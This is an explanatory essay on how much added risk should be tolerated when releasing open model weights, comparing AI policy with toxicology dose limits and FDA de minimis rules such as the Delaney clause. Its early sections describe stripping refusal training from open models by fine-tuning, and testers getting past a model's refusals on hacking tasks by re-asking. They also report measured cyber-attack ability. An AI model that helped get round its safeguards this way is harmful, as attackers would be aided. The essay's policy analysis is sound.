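# Setting acceptable marginal risk thresholds for releasing model weights

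## Open weights and the question of how much added risk is too much

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, and training adjusts them using a vast number of examples. They determine what the model produces for any input, so anyone with a copy of them and the necessary hardware can run the model.

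Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models private and give customers access over the internet. Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and others have published weights. Developers that publish often argue that similar models, or plain web search, already offer a criminal much the same help, so the new release makes little difference. That difference is usually called marginal risk, which is the expected harm with a release minus the expected harm without it, for a stated baseline. The baseline is the state of the world used for comparison, and people disagree about which one to use. The argument may well be right in a given case, but deciding whether the added risk is acceptable requires a numerical estimate and a limit to compare it with.

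### What publication changes

A closed model runs on machines that its developer controls, so the developer can scan requests for signs of misuse, ban a user, repair a safeguard after someone breaks it, or withdraw the model. A developer permanently loses these options on releasing the weights, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, pointed out in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

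Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and this safeguard is part of the weights they release. Anyone with the weights can remove it by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples they choose. Researchers have looked for ways to make open models resist this, but fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse these protections, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that with enough data the method works on any model. Tamper-resistance can therefore only make removal harder. Leaving dangerous topics out of the original training data seems more robust. Users may not even need to remove the safeguards. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro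 on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

Closed models can be misused too. Users trick them with clever prompts, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. But the developer of a closed model can respond, whereas nobody can recall weights once they are released. A hosting site can take the file down, but people who already have it can pass it on. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the example of Mistral, which published its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution.

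The same properties produce the benefits. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone. A university laboratory can study how the model works inside, which much safety research requires, and no supplier can alter or retire the model halfway through an experiment. People can also adapt a model for uses that no large company would bother with. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for openness, describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that is building speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Any limit on release would sacrifice some benefits of this kind, so a limit of zero added risk is hard to defend.

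### Risk, and two kinds of limit

Safety engineers use "risk" to mean the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 people comes to 0.05 expected deaths a year.

Multiplying, however, discards information that matters a good deal here. Take a town of 10,000 people and two possible factories. The first emits a pollutant that gives each resident, independently of the others, a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year. The second emits nothing, but has a one-in-a-million chance each year of an explosion that would kill the whole town. Individual risk, the chance that one exposed person comes to harm per year or per lifetime, is one in a million per year in both cases. Expected deaths are also the same, at 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01 a year. Yet the first factory kills one person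 about once a century, while the second will most likely never kill anyone but could kill everyone in the town at once. The factories differ in societal risk, which is the frequency of events that harm many people at once, by number harmed. Engineers draw it as a curve on an F/N diagram, with the number of deaths (N) along the bottom and the frequency (F) up the side.

A limit on one kind of risk cannot replace a limit on the other. Primatech (2012), a process-safety consultancy, makes the general point that a risk estimate must match the type and form of the criterion used to judge it. Misuse of open models creates both kinds of risk. Fraud and fake sexual images harm many separate victims one at a time, much like the pollutant. An engineered pathogen or an attack on a power grid would be more like the explosion, and most of the debate about releasing weights concerns this second kind.

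A risk threshold is a limit stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sketches a possible equivalent for AI, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. The paper leaves both numbers blank. Because its example limits an increase in likelihood, it is already a limit on marginal risk.

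A capability threshold is a level of measured model ability at which extra safeguards or limits on release apply, such as the point at which a model can give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Capability is much easier to measure than risk, because risk also depends on how many people want such a weapon, how competent they are, and how well prepared everyone else is. A model has the same capabilities behind a monitored interface as on a download site, but the risks differ. A capability threshold applies equally to both unless the rule accounts for the form of release.

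Koessler and colleagues thought risk thresholds were better founded than capability thresholds, but that risk estimates were too unreliable to base decisions on. As a compromise, they recommended setting a risk threshold first, working out which capabilities would push the risk above it, and using those capabilities as the everyday trigger. Developers have mostly skipped the first step. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers of advanced AI most often use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) notes that nobody has yet articulated risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. It adds that the margin of safety has to be different for these models because developers lose most of the measures they could otherwise take after deployment.

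### Where the marginal test came from

In early 2024, the debate over open models was at a stalemate. One side showed that an open language model could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and the other replied that this information was already on the internet. Both were correct, but neither had measured how much the model added to what people could already find online.

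*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes six steps for studying the risk that open models add, drawing on threat modelling in computer security. The analyst first identifies who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. The analyst then assesses the risk that already exists without open models and the existing defences against it, before examining the evidence of marginal risk in the fourth step. In the last two steps, the analyst considers how easily defenders could adapt, possibly with the help of the same models, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

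They then used this scheme to assess earlier research, taking one study for each of seven misuse routes: spear-phishing (scam messages tailored to the victim), cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images of people who had not consented, and child sexual abuse material. In six of the seven, the analysis was incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues noted that these studies were not necessarily flawed, but were insufficient on their own to show whether open models had raised the risk to society.

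Two trial runs of the scheme gave opposite results. For sexual images made without consent, marginal risk was already considerable. Photoshop had existed for decades, but a fine-tuned open model let people with no skill produce images of a specific person on a laptop or even a phone, and there had been real victims. For automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, marginal risk looked low. Attackers already had tools for this, the researchers knew of no successful use of an open model for it, and defenders could use the models too. This second finding depended on the stated assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing, so the 2024 finding is best read as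 applying only to the models of that year.

As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged, the scheme also does not determine whether to release a model's weights, even if an analyst completes all six steps perfectly. It provides no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk, and it leaves out risks that nobody has thought of yet.

The US government took up the same idea that July. President Biden had ordered a report on open weights in an October 2023 executive order, and NTIA, which prepared it, collected 332 public comments and adopted marginal risk as its frame. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines. Future releases also had to add to the risk from weights already in circulation. NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to determine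 whether restrictions were warranted, or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for now, collect and evaluate evidence, and stay ready to act.

When evidence is thin, waiting for more is reasonable if a mistake can be undone. This is harder to defend for open weights, which cannot be recalled once released. NTIA recognised that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof that a model is too dangerous to release might arrive only after its release. It also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. Later users of NTIA's marginal risk test have not always heeded that warning, but the test is still in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes marginal risk as one approach to the policy problem of open weights, and Ziosi and colleagues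 found that many AI organisations rely on it, though their baselines differ.

### How far open models trail closed ones

NTIA wanted the government to track, among other things, the lag between a capability appearing in a closed model and in an open one. Estimates at the time varied widely. In comments included in NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, one organisation estimated the lag at about a year and a half and another at six months to a year. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated it at four to eight months.

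The newest general estimate gives a shorter lag for the best open model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as each leading open model on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out a month earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap to the most advanced systems is probably larger, because the method counts only public models and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

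General ability is a rough guide to danger, so measurements of hacking ability are more relevant. AISI tested open and closed models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated network attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest open model at the time, GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from just under seven months earlier on the long attack. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate on a newer model, GLM-5.3, and an index from the research group Epoch AI. The two estimates use different scales, so they do not show that the gap is widening again.

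AISI's test networks had no active defenders, which makes them easier to attack than a well-guarded company's. But the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and they think they slightly underestimated them. The open models were also cheaper to run. One long attack run cost about $85 on the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. These tests didn't measure the gap between open and closed models in biology, which could be quite different.

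A short lag between a closed model and an open one that matches it is not reassuring, because the lag is roughly the time defenders have to prepare. An open model adds risk even if it can only do what a closed model could do a few months earlier. The closed model was monitored and its developer could switch it off, whereas the open release makes the same ability permanently available without either safeguard.

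Suppose a careful team estimates that one such release would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people from 1 in 10,000 to 1.1 in 10,000. That adds 0.01 expected deaths a year, the same as either of the two factories. Should the developer publish the weights? The six steps of 2024 end before this decision, and NTIA advised continued monitoring. Regulators of chemicals, food additives and radiation have faced the same question for about seventy years, about products that people wanted and that nobody could make perfectly safe. They have had to decide how small an added risk must be before they may ignore it, and how large an added risk they may knowingly accept.

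## How toxicology turns measured harm into a permitted dose

Toxicologists cannot ethically feed people a suspect preservative until some fall ill, so they feed it to animals, at doses far higher than anyone would eat, and work out a permitted human dose from the results. For most substances, they assume that a low enough dose does no harm, so they find a dose that appeared harmless in animals and divide it by a safety factor. For many substances that cause cancer, they assume that no dose is completely safe and estimate how far the risk falls as the dose falls.

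### Dividing by a hundred

Suppose a laboratory feeds a preservative to four groups of rats every day, at 0, 5, 50 and 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg). The rats on 500 mg/kg develop liver damage, and the rats on lower doses look the same as those that got none. The no-effect dose, the highest dose at which the laboratory observed no adverse effect, is 50 mg/kg. Dividing it by 100 gives an acceptable daily intake of 0.5 mg/kg. A person who weighs 60 kg could therefore eat 0.5 × 60 = 30 mg of the preservative every day. If bakers put 100 mg into each kilogram of bread, that person would reach the limit at 300 grams of bread a day.

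The World Health Organization (WHO) defines the acceptable daily intake as a daily dose that appears, on the facts known at the time, to be "without appreciable risk" over a lifetime. No binding rule puts a number on "appreciable", according to *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013). WHO guidance describes the intake as an opinion that carries no guarantee of absolute safety.

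Lehman and Fitzhugh, two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, first proposed the factor of 100 in 1954, without deriving it from data. In June 1957 an expert committee of the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization endorsed the figure while calling it arbitrary. The committee wanted the margin to cover differences between species, the far larger number of people than test animals, the variety of illnesses among those people, the difficulty of estimating how much they eat, and the chance that additives make each other more harmful.

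Today the hundredfold margin is usually explained as two factors of ten, one for people being more sensitive than the test animals and one for some people being more sensitive than others. The National Academies' *Problems of Risk Estimation* (1980) credits this reasoning to Lehman and Fitzhugh, but Martin and colleagues date the split to the 1970s and early 1980s. Dourson and Stara (1983) also treat the two tens as an interpretation of the original hundred that later authors suggested. The later date fits better with the committee's five reasons. It also means that the margin once had to cover combinations of additives and no longer does, although the number never changed.

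A factor of ten is often enough in each case, but not always. Martin and colleagues cite a comparison of 61 cancer drugs in which the toxic dose for mice was more than ten times the highest dose patients could tolerate for 37% of the drugs. For dogs, this was true of only 3%. Cancer drugs are an imperfect guide, since doctors give them to very sick people at nearly toxic doses. For variation between individuals, an analysis of 490 lethality tests suggested that a factor of ten would be too small for 8% of the chemicals, and those tests used rats, which vary less than people do. Martin and colleagues conclude that the factor of one hundred was meant to be adequate in ordinary cases, not in the worst case.

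The toxicologist Andrew Renwick later divided each factor of ten into smaller factors, so that regulators could replace one when they had data on a particular chemical. He chose default values that still multiplied to 100 because this "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

Regulators divide by larger factors when the evidence is poor. A study of pulegone, a component of mint oils, did not identify a harmless dose, and the lowest harmful dose it found was 37.5 mg/kg. *Risk Assessment of Pulegone in Foods Based on Benchmark Dose–Response Modeling* (2024) explains that the usual practice would then be to divide that dose by between 300 and 1,000. That would give an acceptable daily intake between 0.0375 and 0.125 mg/kg.

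### Replacing the no-effect dose with a curve

A study can miss a dose's harm if it tests too few animals. If a dose injures one rat in ten, a group of ten rats has a 35% chance of showing no injuries (0.9^10), while a group of 50 has about a 0.5% chance. Small studies therefore tend to produce higher no-effect doses, so a manufacturer who tests fewer animals can get a higher limit. The National Academies pointed out in 1980 that the acceptable daily intake does not explicitly account for this. According to Martin and colleagues, effects as large as 25% have gone undetected at some no-effect doses.

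The result also depends on what the researchers count as harm. In a study of the insecticide diazinon, they counted a drop in a blood enzyme as adverse only if it reached 20%. A dose that lowered the enzyme by 19% therefore became the no-effect dose.

The benchmark dose avoids much of this trouble. The toxicologist picks a small but measurable response, such as liver damage in an extra 10% of animals, then fits a curve to the results from all the dose groups and finds the dose at which the curve reaches that response. Because the data are noisy, a range of doses is compatible with them, and the toxicologist takes the low end of that range, usually the lower 95% confidence limit. This figure replaces the no-effect dose and is divided by 100 as before.

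Suppose the curve for the preservative reaches 10% at 90 mg/kg, with a lower limit of 60 mg/kg. The acceptable daily intake is then 0.6 mg/kg. With fewer rats, the best estimate might still be 90, but the lower limit might fall to 30 and the permitted intake to 0.3. This gives the manufacturer a reason to run a stronger study. The method also uses the shape of the whole curve, and its result doesn't have to be one of the doses the laboratory tested, so many regulators now prefer this method when the data can support a curve.

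Changing the method can change the limit considerably. European regulators assessed isoeugenol, a flavour compound in nutmeg, because fish farmers use it as an anaesthetic. They divided a harmful dose of 75 mg/kg by 1,000 to get a limit of 0.075 mg/kg. To reach 1,000, they multiplied the usual factor of 100 by 2, because they had no harmless dose to start from, and by 5, for the seriousness of the effect and flaws in the main study. *Risk Assessment of Isoeugenol in Food Based on Benchmark Dose—Response Modeling* (2023) used a benchmark dose instead, which made the factor of 2 unnecessary. Even with the smaller factor, its limit was 0.016 mg/kg, almost five times stricter. The difference had little practical importance because Europeans take in only about 0.002 mg/kg a day.

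### Drawing a line to zero

Some chemicals cause cancer by damaging DNA, and in principle one damaged cell can grow into a tumour. Lowering the dose makes this less likely but never impossible, so no safety factor can produce a dose with zero risk.

Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976) gave a more general argument for expecting some risk at every dose. People already develop cancer from other causes. If a chemical adds to an existing process, the population is partway up the dose-response curve before any exposure, and a small dose moves it slightly further up. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so at low doses the added risk is proportional to the dose under almost any model. The argument depends on the chemical adding to an existing process, which is hard to establish for a particular substance.

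The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a straight line to estimate cancer risk at low doses when the evidence about how a chemical causes cancer supports one, and by default when the mechanism is unknown. If there is good evidence that the mechanism isn't linear at low doses, the agency can use a benchmark dose and safety factors instead.

A worked example shows the steps. Suppose a laboratory gives a solvent to groups of 50 rats for two years, and the fitted curve reaches a 10% extra risk of tumours at a dose whose lower confidence limit is 8 mg/kg a day. Small animals process most chemicals faster for their weight than people do, so the toxicologist divides the rat dose by about four to get an equivalent human dose of 2 mg/kg. A straight line from that point down to zero has a slope of 0.1 ÷ 2 = 0.05 for each mg/kg a day. The formula for any lower dose is then:

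**extra lifetime risk = slope × daily dose**

If the regulator allows an extra lifetime risk of one in a million, the permitted dose is 0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 mg/kg a day. For a 70 kg person, that is 0.0014 mg a day. If the whole dose comes from two litres of drinking water a day, each litre may contain 0.0007 mg of the solvent.

Because the line starts from a lower confidence limit on the dose, its slope is an upper estimate of the risk. The true risk is probably smaller and could be zero. It could also be larger, for example if the chemical causes several kinds of tumour and the toxicologist counted only one.

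### Risks that no experiment can show

An ordinary animal test, with about 50 animals in each group, can support a curve down to an extra risk of between 1% and 10%. A risk of one in a million is at least 10,000 times smaller. A laboratory would need about three million rats to have a 95% chance of seeing even one tumour at that level, assuming rats never get the tumour naturally. Toxicologists therefore have to assume the shape of the curve at such low risks, and the limit depends heavily on what they assume. The table shows the solvent's limit under three different assumptions.

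| Assumption about low doses | Permitted dose (mg/kg a day) |
|---|---|
| Risk falls in proportion to the dose | 0.00002 |
| Risk falls with the square of the dose | 0.006 |
| A safe dose exists, so divide the rat dose of 8 mg/kg by 100 | 0.08 |

The strictest and loosest limits differ by a factor of 4,000, and the experiment provides little basis for choosing between them. At half the starting dose, the straight line predicts tumours in 5% of the rats and the squared curve predicts 2.5%. In a group of 50, that is two or three rats compared with one or two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

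Curves fitted to real data also diverge at low doses. The National Academies fitted two standard curves to measurements of the thymus, an immune organ, in animals that had eaten the dioxin TCDD. The acceptable daily intake for TCDD was 0.0001 micrograms per kilogram, a hundredth of the no-effect dose. At that intake, one curve predicted that the thymus of male rats would shrink by 0.0004% and the other by 0.02%, a fiftyfold difference. Both effects are tiny, so the disagreement matters less here than it would for cancer.

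Even with a single type of dose-response curve, the risk at low doses can be almost unknown. The committee used a rat study of the disinfectant hexachlorophene, with 20 animals in each group, to estimate the chance of brain lesions at a thousandth of the no-effect dose. The best estimate was about 3 in 100,000. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3 in 100 million, a negligible risk, to 9.5%, which would be a public health disaster.

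In a chapter for a handbook on estimating the risk of chemical injury, Day refused to model risks at doses where they cannot be observed, and found attempts to do so unpersuasive. This position is scientifically respectable, but regulators still have to decide how much solvent to allow in water.

Mantel and Bryan (1961) proposed a way to set a permitted dose without claiming to know the true risk. They argued that regulators need a cautious, indirect procedure because nobody can directly observe that a risk is very low. Their procedure required an agreed definition of "virtual safety", a high level of statistical assurance and a deliberately shallow curve, in which risk falls slowly as the dose falls. They admitted that all of these choices were arbitrary. For methylcholanthrene, which causes cancer in mice, they set virtual safety at a risk of one in 100 million and calculated a dose of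 0.00000009 mg per mouse.

A rule of this kind can be useful even if its estimates are wrong. The National Academies' *Inference Guidelines for Risk Assessment* (1983) describes such rules as choices made in advance for cases where the data are inadequate, such as which low-dose curve to use. Fixing the curve beforehand stops a company or an agency from trying several and keeping the one that gives the most convenient answer. It also lets regulators treat different chemicals consistently. But the resulting limit shouldn't be read as a forecast. If a million people drank the permitted amount of solvent all their lives, there would be no good grounds to expect exactly one extra cancer.

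This defence works better for the straight line than for the factor of 100. The line probably errs on the side of caution for most chemicals, but comparisons between species show that a factor of ten can be too small. *The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* (2021) rejects the complaint that such factors are arbitrary, on the grounds that we should ask only for as much precision as the subject allows. That is a good reason to accept a rough number, but only data on people and animals can show whether the number is cautious enough.

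### What the methods need

Both methods start from a measurable dose, which must be the same quantity in the laboratory and in ordinary life. Milligrams per kilogram meet this condition reasonably well after adjustment for the size of the animal. Dividing the dose by 100 also makes sense only if a regulator can reduce it by a known amount and has good reason to expect less harm as a result.

They also need a measured response. When the National Academies looked for studies suitable for curve-fitting, they found that even the highest doses tested of the herbicide Amiben and of methyl methacrylate, an ingredient of plastics, had produced no toxic effects, so there was no curve to fit. A finding of no harm is informative only if the experiment could have detected harm. A toxicologist could still divide the highest dose by 100, but the result would mainly reflect where the laboratory had stopped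 raising the dose.

Finally, the arithmetic works only if the exposed population does not adapt to the limit. A liver breaks down a preservative the same way whether or not a government regulates it, and people who buy bread are not seeking a harmful dose. Someone who was could eat more bread or buy the pure chemical, and the acceptable daily intake would offer no protection. Toxicologists rarely have to mention this condition, but it is an obvious one to check before applying their arithmetic to AI models, which some people misuse on purpose.

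Even when all these conditions hold, somebody still has to choose the level of added risk, because the same arithmetic can give a dose for one in a thousand or one in a million.

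## De minimis risk in food and chemical law

American regulators often use an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as a threshold. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted that figure in the 1970s to mark a de minimis risk, one too small to deserve regulation, whatever the cost of removing it. The name comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles".

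A de minimis risk can still cause harm. If everyone in a country of 340 million people had an added one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer, about 340 of them would develop cancer as a result. A de minimis risk also differs from an acceptable risk, which is judged against benefits, costs and alternatives and can be large. A patient may accept an operation with a 1% chance of death because the disease is worse. Once an agency decides that a risk is de minimis, it can stop considering the product's benefits. A developer who says that an open-weight model adds almost no risk gains the same advantage, because arguing about the model's benefits then seems unnecessary.

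*The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) uses a car to illustrate the difference between a negligible risk and an acceptable one. If nobody could measure when a car was completely still, an agency might count one mile per hour as stopped. But the agency would be wrong to make that the speed limit on a motorway, which should depend on the road, the cars and the value of getting somewhere.

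### Where one in a million came from

Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, traces of a cancer-causing weedkiller turned up in American cranberries, and the health secretary advised people not to buy them, which nearly ruined the industry. The secretary then asked the National Cancer Institute which cancer-causing substances were safe, and at what levels. Nathan Mantel, a statistician there, worked on the answer with Ray Bryan, and their 1961 paper set "virtual safety" at a risk of one in 100 million. According to Kelly, Mantel replied "We just pulled it out of a hat" when asked how he had chosen the number.

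The FDA came to need such a number because farmers were using diethylstilbestrol (DES), a cancer-causing synthetic hormone, to make cattle grow faster. In the 1960s Congress had allowed cancer-causing drugs in livestock if they left "no residue" in food. But a laboratory can only show that any residue is below its method's detection limit. Rodricks (2019), in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*, a memoir of working at the agency, recalls that this limit had become the safety standard by default. The FDA could end up allowing more of a potent carcinogen than of a weak one because the potent one was harder to detect. Limits also tightened whenever chemists improved their instruments. For aflatoxin, a mould poison found in peanuts, the detection limit had fallen to 2 micrograms per kilogram by 1972, a tenth of the level the FDA was enforcing. Enforcing the detection limit instead would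 have condemned a large part of some crops without any new evidence of danger.

In 1973 the FDA proposed to start from risk instead. It would use Mantel and Bryan's procedure to calculate the dose that corresponds to a risk of one in 100 million, and a drug company would need a test sensitive enough to detect that dose. The final rule, in 1977, raised the figure to one in a million. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, a set of notes on the official record, quotes the agency's later explanation that the original figure was "unduly limiting" without much gain for public health. The FDA wanted the highest level that would not significantly increase human cancer risk, so that people could use the drugs and additives. Outside suggestions had ranged from one in 20,000 to one in 100 million. The agency found it difficult to choose between one in 10,000 and one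 in a million, and took the more cautious figure.

Rodricks credits the figure to Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's general counsel, who proposed it after long discussions with the agency's scientists. Rodricks describes it as a policy choice rather than a scientific one. Hutt also dropped the word "virtually" and used to say that the FDA did not permit doses that were only virtually safe.

To show how small the risk was, the FDA noted in 1977 that the average American had about a one in 4,000 chance of dying in a car accident. That was a yearly figure, while the cancer risk was for a lifetime. Over 70 years that chance would be about one in 57, so the comparison made the FDA's figure look less cautious than it was.

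Changing the threshold from one in 100 million to one in a million raised the permitted risk a hundredfold, but raised the permitted dose by much less. In Mantel and Bryan's curve, risk follows the tail of a bell-shaped distribution, and each tenfold cut in the dose moves it one standard deviation further out. A risk of 10% is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, and a risk of one in a million is 4.75. To get from the first risk to the second, the dose has to fall by a factor of 10^3.47, or about 3,000. The table compares this with the figure for the original one-in-100-million threshold and with the straight-line method, leaving aside statistical margins.

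| Curve and target risk | Divide the dose that gives 10% of animals tumours by |
|---|---|
| Mantel and Bryan, one in 100 million | 21,000 |
| Mantel and Bryan, one in a million | 3,000 |
| Straight line, one in a million | 100,000 |

With the same curve, the 1977 change raised the permitted dose about sevenfold. The FDA later switched to the straight line because Mantel and Bryan's curve did not reliably give an upper limit on the risk. Rodricks remembers Hutt proposing the straight line and the new figure together, but the 1977 notice kept the old curve. In this example, one in a million on the straight line is almost five times stricter than one in 100 million on the earlier curve. The target risk alone therefore gives little idea of how cautious a rule is.

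By 1991 the figure had spread to pesticides and hazardous waste sites, and Kelly telephoned officials across the US government to find out where it came from. None of those using it knew. One answered, "My mind is a complete blank," and another, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions." Kelly argued that a number invented for drug residues in meat was not based on evidence about what risk people near a waste site would accept, and that those people or their health officials should make that judgement. The FDA had meant the figure as a level of "essentially zero" risk, below which it did not need to look further, but agencies were now spending billions of dollars to clean up sites to that level.

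The record supports Kelly's view that the number was arbitrary, but gives less support to the idea that it began purely as a screening level and was corrupted by other agencies. In 1979 the FDA was already describing one in a million as an "acceptable risk level", and it had chosen the figure partly to keep useful drugs on the market. Kelly also reports that only two people commented on the figure, whereas the FDA referred to "many comments" that the earlier one was too strict. Kelly and the FDA may have been counting responses to different notices.

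The exact value of an arbitrary risk threshold matters less when it marks which risks to ignore than when it sets a target companies must meet. It hardly matters whether regulators ignore risks below one in a million or one in two million, but the same difference can greatly increase the cost of cleaning up soil if a company must reach the threshold. New Jersey's policy for waste incinerators, which Kelly quotes, avoids this problem by using two numbers. The state treats an added risk below one in a million as negligible and one above one in 10,000 as unacceptable, and it judges everything in between case by case.

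### The Delaney clause

The FDA was setting these levels under a law that seemed to forbid them. In 1958 Congress had required manufacturers to show that food additives were safe. Under a proviso named after Representative James Delaney, no additive counted as safe if it was "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". The clause did not mention dose. According to Rodricks, the reasoning came from the National Cancer Institute, which held that nobody could tell how much or how little of a carcinogen would cause cancer in humans. In 1960 Congress passed a similar clause for colourings.

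Two 1979 decisions by the federal appeals court in Washington gave agencies some discretion to exempt trivial cases. One of them, *Alabama Power v. Costle*, concerned air pollution. The court said that agencies could usually exempt cases where regulation would achieve little or nothing, unless Congress had written an extraordinarily rigid statute. They could not use this power to skip regulation that would do real good but that they thought too expensive, so de minimis risk remained legally separate from acceptable risk.

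*Monsanto v. Kennedy* brought the de minimis idea into food law. Monsanto made drinks bottles from a plastic containing acrylonitrile, and argued that the FDA should not regulate the material as a food additive because no detectable amount got into the drink. The court held that the FDA's commissioner could choose not to treat a substance as an additive if the amount reaching food was too small to raise a health concern.

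Neither decision settled what to do about an additive known to cause cancer. The FDA got around the clause by approving the dye D&C Green No. 5, which contained a trace of a carcinogenic impurity, on the grounds that the dye itself did not cause cancer. The Sixth Circuit upheld the approval in *Scott v. Food and Drug Administration* (1984). The next year the agency began to permit additives that were themselves carcinogenic if the risk was small enough. The Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* described this as overturning a quarter of a century of interpretation.

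The test case involved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, that had caused cancer in laboratory animals. According to Cane's summary of the case, *Public Citizen v. Young*, the FDA estimated the lifetime risk to people at one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. Because both risks were below one in a million, the FDA listed the dyes as safe. According to a Department of Justice brief, the agency argued that a substance posing only a de minimis risk in animals "cannot be said to induce cancer" within the meaning of the clause. In 1987 the appeals court in Washington disagreed, "with some reluctance", because it found that Congress had made no exception for small risks, not because it found the dyes dangerous.

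Critics who mock this result have a strong case on the orange dye. If all 240 million Americans of the time had used it throughout their lives, there would have been about one chance in 80 of a single extra cancer. Even if the FDA's estimate was a thousand times too low, the risk was only one in 19 million. The red dye had much less room for error. The same calculation gives about 27 cancers, or one every two or three years, and if the estimate was ten times too low, the risk was slightly above the FDA's own limit. Low-dose curves that fit the same animal data can easily differ by more than a factor of ten. The Delaney clause avoided this problem because it didn't require an estimate, but a rule based on estimated risk needs a safety margin to allow for such errors.

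The next conflict was over the EPA's decision to allow residues of four cancer-causing pesticides in processed foods because it considered the risk trivial. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), an appeals court ruled that the Delaney clause did not permit this either. Congress responded in 1996 by removing pesticide residues from the clause and requiring "a reasonable certainty of no harm" for residues in both raw and processed food. Several newspapers reported that Congress had repealed the clause, but the food lawyer Jim Turner disputed this. The clause still covers additives and colourings.

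In 1987 the FDA's rule for animal drugs defined "no residue" as a concentration too low to pose a significant risk, which meant a lifetime cancer risk of about one in a million in the test animals. In 1995 the Department of Justice advised that this definition had no legal support, and the FDA later deleted it, as its *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* explains. But the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) still uses one in a million to calculate the concentration that counts as "no significant increase" in cancer risk.

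The FDA still has to apply the original clause. In January 2025 it revoked permission to use Red No. 3, a common dye, with effect from January 2027 for food and January 2028 for medicines that people swallow. The FDA (2025) said it was acting "as a matter of law", in response to a petition that cited studies of cancer in male rats. The clause didn't require evidence of a risk to humans, and AJMC's *FDA Bans Red No. 3 Artificial Dye in Food, Ingested Drugs* (2025) reported that there was none and that the rats had received high doses.

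### Clearing packaging without testing it

Food packaging shows why an agency might want a de minimis level even if it takes small risks seriously. Substances in plastic, paper and glue can pass into food, and the law treats each one that does as a food additive. Merrill, a former FDA chief counsel, counted as many as 10,000 substances used close to food, in packaging, equipment and cleaning products. The FDA's Rulis (1992) pointed out in *Threshold of Regulation* that the law set no minimum exposure, so a barely measurable trace could require a full safety review. Rulis had noted in 1987 that better instruments were making the problem worse, because chemists could now confirm traces of a few parts per billion.

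Industry and officials had been proposing a cut-off for years, including 100 parts per billion of the diet in 1967 and 50 parts per billion in 1969, according to the magazine *Food Safety*. The FDA did not adopt one then because it had no data showing that such levels were safe for untested substances. By the 1990s, it had enough results on other chemicals to make a statistical argument for a cut-off.

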